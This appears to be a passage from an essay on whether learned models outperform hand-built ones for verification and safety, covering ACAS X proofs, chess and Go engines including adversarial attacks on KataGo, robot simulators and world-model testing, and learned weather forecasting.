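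The main reply to the critic is that testing alone can rarely show that failures are rare enough. If N independent tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing with that confidence that fewer than one encounter in a billion fails therefore takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, and they may have to be repeated if the system changes. The same calculation applies to the safety records of cars on public roads.

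A proof covers rare and common situations equally, as long as its assumptions hold. If they hold in 95% of encounters, the proof rules out failure in those but gives no information about the other 5%, so testing can concentrate there.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in this way for an automatic emergency brake. The simulated car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The makers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the middle reading must be accurate because it either comes from the radar or the laser, or is a camera reading that lies between theirs. This holds even if the camera's reading comes from a neural network that nobody understands.

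The researchers proved this case and ran their tests on the remaining conditions. If the proof covers 90% of driving, 3,000 tests without a failure in the other 10% show a failure rate below 0.1% there and below 0.01% overall. The same 3,000 tests spread over all driving would only show an overall rate below 0.1%. Vin and colleagues likewise obtained stronger guarantees than they would have by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. Their result still depends on the makers' guarantees being true.

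For a system like ACAS X, the critic seems right that performance in realistic tests should count most, because its encounters come from ordinary traffic, which testers can sample. The case for testing is weaker for a capable AI that may look for unusual situations.

### Limits of a language that people designed

György and colleagues raise another way the bitter lesson could apply to formal methods. Some AI systems translate a problem into a formal language and then reason in that language. György and colleagues argue, citing Sutton, that a language designed by people may be a poor choice that limits the performance of the whole system. They make the point in one sentence, without an example.

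The proofs about ACAS X are an example, though there the language limited the evidence. In the logic that Jeannin and colleagues used, only one party can make decisions, so the intruder aircraft had to follow a fixed straight line. A longer version of their work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the analysis to follow-up advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) uses a logic for games instead, in which each aircraft makes its own decisions, so the intruder can manoeuvre as well.

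They proved that under certain starting conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The theorem establishes only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to find it.

People can therefore extend a formal language that is too narrow without always having to restart the proofs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reworks one of the original ACAS X proofs so that safety under the formula used to check the table follows from the earlier proof about future moments.

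The narrow logic never affected ACAS X's performance, because nobody had to write the score table in it. The objection by György and colleagues is much stronger against designs in which an AI system has to express its plans or knowledge in a formal language. A poor language would make such a system perform worse, which would give its developers a reason to abandon both the language and the proofs.

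## Learned play and given rules in game-playing programs

Chess and Go are two of Sutton's four cases, and both provide exact scores for comparing hand-written methods with learned ones. In a program for either game, the world model is the rules, which determine which moves are legal and what they do to the board. The program also needs a policy that suggests moves, an evaluation that estimates who is winning, and a search that tries out sequences of moves.

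Between Deep Blue in 1997 and AlphaZero in 2017, learning replaced the hand-written evaluation and policy, but people still wrote the rules. MuZero, in 2019, was the first program in this line to plan without being given the rules.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Deep Blue learned very little. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe in *Deep Blue* how they wired the rules for moving into a chip as an eight-by-eight array of logic, laid out like a chessboard. They created and tuned most of the evaluation function by hand, and grandmasters compiled the opening moves. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games also influenced its choice of openings. Automatic tuning had a small role, for example in showing that the hand-set weights for pawns sheltering the king were too low.

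An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the 1997 rematch, which Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips. But they considered the search good enough, and spent most of their time between the matches on the hand-written evaluation function. Campbell and colleagues credit several factors for Deep Blue's success, not only the deep search that Sutton emphasises. Since computing power and hand-written knowledge both grew between the matches, the results do not show which mattered more.

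Hand-written evaluation never worked well in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it, and programs had to learn. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from human games and then from playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from self-play. It won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

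Both programs still used one human observation about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. AlphaZero did without it, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) do not have this symmetry. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules and a general search procedure, and trained it separately on each of the three games. It then played 100-game matches against a leading program in each:

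- In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.
- In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8.
- In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

Sutton thinks people should not build in symmetries, so the Go result supports him, although this version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish at chess while searching far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Most of AlphaZero's computation went into training, in which 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the self-play games.

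| Program | What people supplied | What it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules, search, evaluation, openings | A few evaluation weights | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, search, human games, symmetries | Policy and evaluation | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, search, symmetries | Policy and evaluation | Beat the AlphaGo that played Lee 100–0 |
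| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules, search | Policy and evaluation | Beat Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero (2019) | Search | Policy, evaluation and a model for planning | Matched AlphaZero in all three games |

AlphaZero depended on the rules it was given more than the phrase "self-taught" suggests. The rules determined the position after every move, both in its games and in its search, and they determined who had won. Because they gave it a perfect simulator, AlphaZero could generate as much correct experience as training required, whereas an error in one rule would have trained it to play a different game.

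### Stockfish's neural evaluation

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero judged positions with a hand-written evaluation function, a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, using a design from computer shogi. The first networks learned largely from scores that Stockfish had produced with the hand-written function. In 2024 the developers deleted that function.

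Stockfish's developers kept its hand-written rules and search when they replaced its hand-written evaluation with a learned one. The search includes a good deal of human chess knowledge, such as the assumption that passing, if it were legal, would nearly always be worse than making a move. With this combination, Stockfish has repeatedly won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs. Sutton would have predicted the switch to a learned evaluation, but nobody had a reason to replace correct rules with learned ones.

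By 2026 these contests are in the past, and researchers use the programs to measure features of the games. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate who will own each part of the board, then calculates from those estimates how tense the position is. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 hide the rules, and some agents that play them write the rules they infer as code.

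### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program designed with problems such as robotics and industrial control in mind, where no perfect simulator exists. The software that ran MuZero's games still applied the rules, supplying the board after every real move, the legal moves in that position and the final result. But when MuZero looked ahead, it predicted the consequences of each move with a learned model.

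The model has three parts, which are neural networks that train together:

- The representation function turns the current board into a hidden state, a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and calculates the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and calculates a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which is an estimate of the final result.

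To choose a move in Go, MuZero encodes the real board once and then runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of possible moves by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. The policy guides the search towards promising moves, and the values estimate how good the resulting positions are. After the board is encoded, the search uses only hidden states.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, for example from move 40. It encodes the board at that point and feeds the next five real moves through the dynamics function. At the start and after each of the five moves, it compares its three predictions with their targets, and training reduces the total error:

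loss = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + c‖θ‖²

Here k runs from 0 to 5. The value target is the game's final result, and the policy target is the set of move probabilities that the full search produced at that point. The reward in a board game comes only at the end. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

No term in the training loss compares a hidden state with the board, so two positions with stones in different places could share a hidden state if they had the same best moves and likely result. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, because it lets the model leave out details that do not matter for planning. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, meaning that it should give the right total reward for a course of action, whatever it represents internally.

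MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules even when it searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

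A learned model replaced an exact one in planning with no loss of playing strength, which is the best evidence from games that the bitter lesson also applies to world models.

### Asking the model a new question

A safety proof requires more from a model than MuZero needs to play. Suppose someone wants to prove that a chess program cannot lose its queen in the next three moves. Under the rules of chess, this is a statement about boards, and a computer can check it by following every legal continuation. Nobody can express the statement directly in MuZero's model, because a hidden state need not record whether the queen is still on the board. Researchers could train another network to reconstruct the board from the hidden state, but MuZero's training does not ensure that the hidden state contains enough information to do so.

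The model does predict who will win, so we can at least use it to state the claim that the program cannot lose within ten moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate the model's predictions are by training MuZero on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards that followed in the real environment.

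Over a few steps, the model was accurate for the policy that had gathered its training data, but its errors grew with the number of steps predicted. The researchers also tested every possible short sequence of actions, such as all 256 ways to push the cart left or right eight times. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model's prediction tended to be. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors in predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

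In another experiment, He and colleagues let the search explore without guidance from the learned policy. This unguided search could find good actions with the true model, but with MuZero's model it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. The learned policy normally hides this weakness by steering the search towards actions for which the model is accurate.

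A proof has to cover every reply, including strange ones that no trained player would choose. A model like MuZero's is likely to be least accurate for those replies. Engineers would have the same problem if they used the old model to check a new policy.

He and colleagues did not test board games, where MuZero's model supported much deeper search, and they warn against applying their results directly to other learned models. They suggest that training a model to predict observations as well as rewards might help it generalise when data are scarce. Such a model would be a better candidate for proofs, but a proof would still require established limits on the model's errors.

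Exact rules can settle questions that nobody considered when writing them, at least in small cases. Deep Blue could consult databases of all chess positions with five or fewer pieces, which recorded whether each was lost with best play. These results follow from the rules, so they hold for any program. The databases had little influence on the match with Kasparov, and Deep Blue had to rely on its estimates for most positions.

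### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo suffered surprising defeats even though its search uses the exact rules of Go. It learned its policy and evaluation through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

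The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written restriction on passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected version, exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

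The strength of KataGo's search depends on its "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

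In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary against each defended program, which had 65,536 visits a move.

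| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on known attack positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% |
| A vision transformer, a different type of neural network | 78% |

The last result counts against the theory that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from nearby points. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Tseng and colleagues found that the defences they tested made attacks require more compute, but none made a program as robust as a human player. They think that training against a much wider range of attacks might eventually work.

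The hand-written restriction on passing worked much better against the weakness it was written to fix. It lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo passed every turn. A short program can check this from the rules of Go, so KataGo can no longer lose by passing too early. The restriction weakened KataGo only slightly. The restricted version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

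This restriction, like the 47-degree cut-off in the hot-water tank, limits a learned system only in a situation that people can define exactly. It did not address the rings, and a similar rule for them would require determining whether a large group of stones can survive, which may depend on a long fight across the board. Because the rules of Go are exact, this could be proved in principle, but the game has far too many positions for anyone to check them all.

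### What the games support

Critics of hand-built models are right about playing strength. In chess and Go, learned evaluations replaced hand-written ones, even in Stockfish, whose developers had spent years refining theirs. MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the exact rules. The critics would also have a very good case against hand-built models for proofs if a proof needed the same kind of model as a strong player.

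Defenders of hand-built models can reply that MuZero succeeded at playing well, but that its model would be a poor basis for a proof about anything it had not learned to predict. The KataGo attacks also show that winning is weak evidence of safety, because a program that beat the best human players could still lose most of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. This happened in Go, which has exact rules and a limited choice of moves, so it is hard to assume that a system that performs well on average will be reliable in less orderly settings.

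A power grid, unlike a game, has no known exact rules, which favours learned models. However, MuZero learned from games that software could run quickly and safely using exact rules. A system that learned by trying actions on a real power grid would get far less experience, and some of its mistakes would cause blackouts.

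## Learned policies and engineered simulators in vision and robotics

Computer vision is the clearest of Sutton's four cases because programmers had no equivalent of the rules of chess or Go to write into an image recognition system. Robotics, which is not among the four, has a more mixed record. Learned policies have replaced many hand-designed controllers, but some of the best policies were trained in simulators that engineers wrote from the laws of physics.

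### Image recognition

Before 2012, programs usually recognised images in two stages. A hand-designed procedure turned the image into a list of features, and a learning algorithm used them to categorise the image. One example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, is the histogram of oriented gradients, which records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction in each part of the image.

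From 2010, researchers compared such programs in an annual contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each program trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the program's five best guesses do not include the right category.

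According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), no entry in the ImageNet contest used deep learning before 2012, and the best error rate until then was 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet, the only deep neural network entered, won with 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. By 2014, nearly all entries were deep networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%, and 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year.

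*Dive into Deep Learning* describes AlexNet as largely an improved version of LeNet, a 1995 network, but much larger and trained on far more data with faster processors. This is close to what one would expect from Sutton's essay.

Researchers designed features by hand to approximate a definition of how a cat looks. A cat may be black or white, curled up or stretching, or half hidden behind a chair at dusk. A definition in terms of pixels would have to include all these images and exclude foxes. People recognise cats without being able to state the rule they use, so more time would probably not have helped the experts. By contrast, an engineer can state everything the proof requires about the heater and the storage tank in two or three sentences.

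This creates a difficulty for safety specifications about objects that a system has to recognise. Suppose a robot arm must never come within 50 centimetres of a person. Engineers can write this rule in terms of positions, but not in terms of pixels. The proof then needs a statement that connects the camera to those positions, such as that the detector reports every person in the room and locates each one to within 20 centimetres. If this is true, an arm that always stays at least 70 centimetres from each reported position meets the specification.

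The statement about the detector, however, covers a neural network's output for every image the camera might produce, and engineers would have to support it mainly with tests. Even the 2017 ImageNet winner left the right category out of its five guesses for about one photograph in 44.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a specification that doesn't depend on recognition. A robot that stops whenever a laser scanner detects anything solid within 50 centimetres needs no definition of a person. But such a robot can't pick anything up, so for many useful jobs the specification has to distinguish people from objects.

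### Model-based control of legged robots

Engineers traditionally used model-based control for legged robots, calculating the robot's movements from equations that describe its body. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design. One module treats the robot as a point mass on a massless leg and calculates where the next foot should land. Another plans the foot's path through the air, and a tracking module moves the joints to follow it.

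Such simple equations are accurate only for a limited range of movements, so engineers restrict the robot to those movements, often by keeping its acceleration low and its body upright. Highly trained engineers also spend months designing and tuning a controller for each new robot, or even for each new manoeuvre. Some researchers calculate the whole motion from a fuller model, but they usually have to specify in advance where the robot may touch the ground. Hwangbo and colleagues judged these methods to perform worse than the best modular controllers.

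Reinforcement learning can replace such a controller with a neural network. Training the network on a real robot would take weeks or months, and an untrained network can make the robot move suddenly enough to be dangerous. Researchers therefore do most of the training in simulation.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They simulated its body and feet with standard equations for rigid bodies, contact and friction. The motors were much harder to simulate because they contain springs, gears and electronics with delays. An earlier hand-built model of the motors had nearly a hundred parameters. The researchers instead trained a small neural network on less than four minutes of data from the real robot. The network predicts each joint's torque from the joint's recent movements.

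At each training step, the policy set target positions for the joints, the motor network predicted the torques, and the simulator used the equations to calculate how the body would move. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than 11 hours on a desktop computer. To stop the policy from relying on exact measurements, the researchers trained it on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses by up to 15% and the centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres.

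The policies worked on the real robot, ANYmal, without further training. When the robot followed the same random commands with each controller, its average speed error was 0.143 metres a second with the learned controller and 0.231 with the best existing one. The learned controller also used about 30% less torque. With another policy, the robot ran at 1.5 metres a second, up from its previous record of 1.2. A third policy got it back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the researchers tried.

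Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with a hand-built model of the motors, which they had tuned for more than a week, and with a model of ideal motors. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling, so the method depended on the learned motor network, even though it was a small part of the simulator. The network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres on data from the trained policies, compared with 0.74 on data like its training data. This is a milder form of the weakness that He and colleagues found in MuZero's model, whose predictions were worse for actions the policy rarely chose.

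In the later *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the robot used three learned modules to find its way across obstacles and climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

### Drone racing

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their drone Swift against three human champions through a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human pilot. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

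Engineers wrote most of Swift's simulator as equations for the propellers, motors, battery and flight controller. Air resistance and similar forces are hard to derive from theory, so the engineers used physics to choose the terms of a formula and fitted its coefficients to real flights. Training the policy took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes.

The researchers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and measured where the simulator was wrong. They added statistical corrections for the drone's motion and for errors in its estimate of its own position, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. Unlike Hwangbo and colleagues, they did not vary the drone's physical properties at random.

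Swift also outperformed traditional planning and control methods under realistic conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the traditional methods matched or beat Swift with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but that their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed. But Swift can also fail if a change in lighting makes the track look different from the images used to train the neural network that finds the gates in the camera image.

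### Table tennis

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot that Ammann used as an example of a good-enough abstraction. The team trained the robot's policies entirely in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They represented the paddle's soft rubber with two joints that act as springs and dampers (Ammann describes three springs) and randomly varied the friction and damping of the table and paddle.

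This model of the rubber was not good enough for every shot. The team found that topspin and underspin balls needed very different damping values, so the simulator switched between them depending on the spin. For some skills they also had to add a small learned layer to the policy to correct its response to topspin. In simulation the policies typically returned more than 80% of balls, but real return rates were lower, often because the ball landed just past the end of the table.

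The team took the starting position, speed and spin of each simulated ball from real play. They began with 40 minutes of people playing each other and balls from a throwing machine. Then they trained the robot, had it play against people, added the new balls to the data and trained it again. After seven rounds with more than 50 opponents, they had about 14,200 balls from rallies.

The finished robot had 17 separately trained skills, such as returning a serve or hitting fast. It used five hand-written rules to help choose a skill for the next ball, so the policy, like the simulator, contained human knowledge. The robot won 13 of 29 matches. It won all of its matches against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against the most advanced players.

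Sony's robot Ace has since reached a higher level with a similar approach. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that Ace's policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a "physics-accurate simulation", using starting conditions from recorded human games. Ace won several matches against elite players and one against a professional. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, it beat three of four new opponents at a later tournament in December 2025 and lost to a professional.

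Learned models are also replacing some of the equations in robot table tennis. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026) compared a physics-based predictor of the ball's flight with a learned one. The policy hit and returned more real balls with the learned predictor in every comparison.

### Why these simulators are not yet proof models

All these simulators contain human knowledge of space, objects and forces, which Sutton advised against building in. They are much less exact than the rules AlphaZero was given, but randomisation and a little real data made up for many of their errors. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months, even after changes to the robot added about 2 kilograms and gave one joint drive a spring three times stiffer.

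Randomisation does not provide the sound overapproximation that a proof needs, although both allow for a range of possible robots. Training on 30 random robots does not show what happens with every robot in the range, and the range may not include the real one. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of how mass is distributed in the robot's body, but varied the masses by only 15%. Their robot still walked well, but a proof could not rely on that range.

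### Testing robots in generated video

Engineered simulators have been less successful for household objects. Somebody has to make a digital copy of each item, cloth and liquids are hard to simulate, and matching the look of a real room can take months. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) instead used a learned world model, which they made by further training Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of robots.

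A test starts with images from the robot's four cameras. The policy takes these images as input and outputs the robot's next movements, and the video model generates the images the cameras would record during those movements. The generated images then go back to the policy, and this continues for 8 seconds. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot completed its task.

The researchers compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The model ranked the versions accurately on ordinary tasks, but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. For one policy, they also added unfamiliar objects or changed the background. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

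Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not how close they are to each other. If three policies succeed 50, 60 and 70% of the time and the model predicts 10, 20 and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is 40 points too low. Such predictions may be good enough for choosing the best policy, but they are not good enough for deciding whether a policy is safe to use.

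Tests in the video model revealed some dangerous behaviour. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was nearby, the robot touched the hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both failures with real props. Such tests are useful for finding hazards without exposing anyone to them, but finding two failures doesn't show that there are no others. The video model also has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

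### Agreement with real trials in newer work

Several studies from 2026 report better agreement, but the numbers depend heavily on the test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 540 evaluations, used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos, and found a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) used 105 attempts by seven policies from the same real-robot evaluation project, RoboArena, and found a correlation of 0.61 for its model, SkeLAM.

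Both studies gave the world model a complete sequence of the policy's actions, so the policy never had to respond to the generated images. This makes the test easier, and the actions may even reveal the result. For example, a robot that misses a cup will often reach for it again.

The SkeLAM study also shows that a world model can predict success rates with a fairly low average error without reproducing any of the real successes. The study's percentages imply that only 9 of the 105 real attempts succeeded, and SkeLAM reproduced 3 of them. Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA's video model, reproduced none, yet its predicted success rates were wrong by only 7.6 percentage points on average. Predicting failure every time would have given an average error of 8.6 points.

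Training on more physical information can help. *Physical Canvas* (2026) added supervision about the scene's state to a model that combines vision and touch. Across four tasks, the model's average correlation with real trials rose from 0.60 to 0.89.

Other models make tasks look too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models often showed the robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested also made tasks look easier than they were, though the comparison used only five real attempts for each policy and task. Since the Veo model erred in the other direction, developers can't correct for the bias by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

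An error that turns failures into successes is especially harmful in safety testing because it hides the failures the test is meant to find. *WorldFailBench* (2026) points out that a world model can match a policy's success rate without reproducing how the policy fails. For instance, a real robot and a simulated one might each fail 20% of the time, but one drops the cup and the other crushes it. The benchmark also compares the kinds of failure and checks whether small changes in a scene turn success into failure in the world model as they do in the reference environment.

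Some of these studies, including DreamTrue and *PrimeSim* (2026), use an engineered simulator as that reference. *PrimeSim*'s model ranked eight policies in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates were within 2.8 percentage points of the simulator's on average. This suggests that a learned model can imitate an engineered simulator very well on familiar tasks, but it does not show how well either one predicts a real robot's behavior.

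### What would count as a win for the objection

The objection would hold in robotics if developers replaced engineered simulators with learned models in both training and safety testing because the learned models worked better for both. Replacing them only in training would be weaker evidence, because developers can correct a policy trained in a flawed simulator after trying it on a real robot, but they may not notice a flaw in the safety test until someone gets hurt.

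Engineers still write the simulators for walking, drone racing and table tennis, and learned models correct the parts that engineers find hardest to describe, so the objection has not been borne out in these areas. It is closer to being borne out in training robots to handle everyday objects. The Gemini Robotics policies in the Veo tests learned from a year of recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so real demonstrations served much of the purpose that simulated practice served for ANYmal. Learned world models may also take over more of the training. *Physical Canvas* is meant for learning as well as testing, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the general approach.

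Safety testing has changed less. Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining many generated tests with careful small-scale tests on real hardware. Their method can replace an engineered simulator for household scenes that nobody had simulated well. However, it covers only 8 seconds at a time, and people still have to judge the videos.

Some of the knowledge in engineered simulators would remain useful for proofs even if the simulators disappeared from both uses. ANYmal's joints can produce at most 40 newton-metres of torque, and an engineer can use that limit in a proof whether the policy learned from equations, demonstrations or generated video. She could not extract a comparable limit from a video model's weights.

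## Learned and hand-built models of weather, proteins, epidemics and economies

Engineers still write most of the physics in the simulators that train walking robots and racing drones. In weather forecasting, however, learned systems compete with a hand-built physics model that scientists have improved for decades. This competition directly tests whether hand-built predictive models fall behind once computation is plentiful. Proteins, epidemics and economies provide further tests, and epidemics and economies also involve people who change their behaviour.

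### Forecasting from equations

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The computer uses equations for the motion of air and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how fast each quantity is changing. From these rates it calculates the values a few minutes later, and it repeats the process until it reaches the day being forecast.

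One term of one equation illustrates the method. Let T be the temperature, x the distance eastwards and u the speed of a wind from the west. The wind alone changes the temperature at a fixed place at the rate

∂T/∂t = −u ∂T/∂x.

If the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second and the air is 1 degree colder for every 100 kilometres further west, the temperature falls by 0.36 degrees an hour.

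Single clouds are too small for the grid, so scientists represent their average effect with simplified formulas tuned to data. The model also needs a starting state, which forecasters produce by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations. This "analysis" is their best estimate of the weather at that moment.

The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run with cells about 9 kilometres wide. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 30% of the runs produce rain, the estimated chance of rain is about 30%.

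### Learned weather models

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, forecasts the weather without using physical equations. It is a neural network that takes the current weather and predicts the weather 6 hours later, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes. GenCast, its successor, generates many possible forecasts, like an ensemble.

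ECMWF has since built its own learned system, AIFS. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, the single-forecast version went into operation on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version followed later that year. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (ECMWF, 2026) reports that, in forecasts several days ahead, AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physical IFS for most variables. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the learned ensemble improves on the physical one by up to 25% but gives worse forecasts high in the atmosphere.

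The learned system has also expanded into new areas. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that the system reduced errors in wave height by about 10%, equivalent to roughly an extra day of warning. ECMWF has still kept its physical model. It upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 and plans further versions of each.

A network with no equations for the atmosphere overtook a model based on them in average accuracy, as Sutton's essay would lead one to expect. The network produces a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor.

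However, these networks learned from the physical model's output. GraphCast trained on ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physical model. *AIFS* (2024) trained on ERA5 and on analyses from the IFS, and each new forecast starts from an IFS analysis.

The dependence became visible when ECMWF upgraded the physical system, because the upgrade changed the data from which AIFS starts. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new learned ensemble lost some skill compared with the old one, especially in the Arctic. Training on prototype data from the upgraded system had reduced the loss.

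This dependence may not last, just as Stockfish kept its neural networks after dropping the hand-written evaluation first used to train them. Researchers have already built the first weather models that forecast directly from observations. If these become as good as the other learned models, the physical model will no longer be necessary for training or for starting a forecast.

### Record-breaking weather

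Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that models that learn from past weather do badly when the weather goes beyond anything in the past. In the journal version, published the next year as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, they defined a record as a value outside the 1979 to 2017 range for that place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records over land, many of them from neighbouring places during the same heatwave.

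Most of the learned models, including GraphCast, beat HRES on temperature overall, but HRES beat all of them on records at nearly all lead times. The learned models usually underpredicted temperatures during record heat and overpredicted them during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely limited to the range of past extremes. Zhang and colleagues suggested that physical equations have no such limit because they also apply to conditions nobody has seen.

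Some of the difference comes from what each forecast represents. Suppose there is a 40% chance of 42 degrees tomorrow and a 60% chance of 36, and the record is 40. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the mean, 38.4, which is not a record. A single physical run gives one possible future, so it may well show 42. The physical run will look better on days that break the record and worse on other days.

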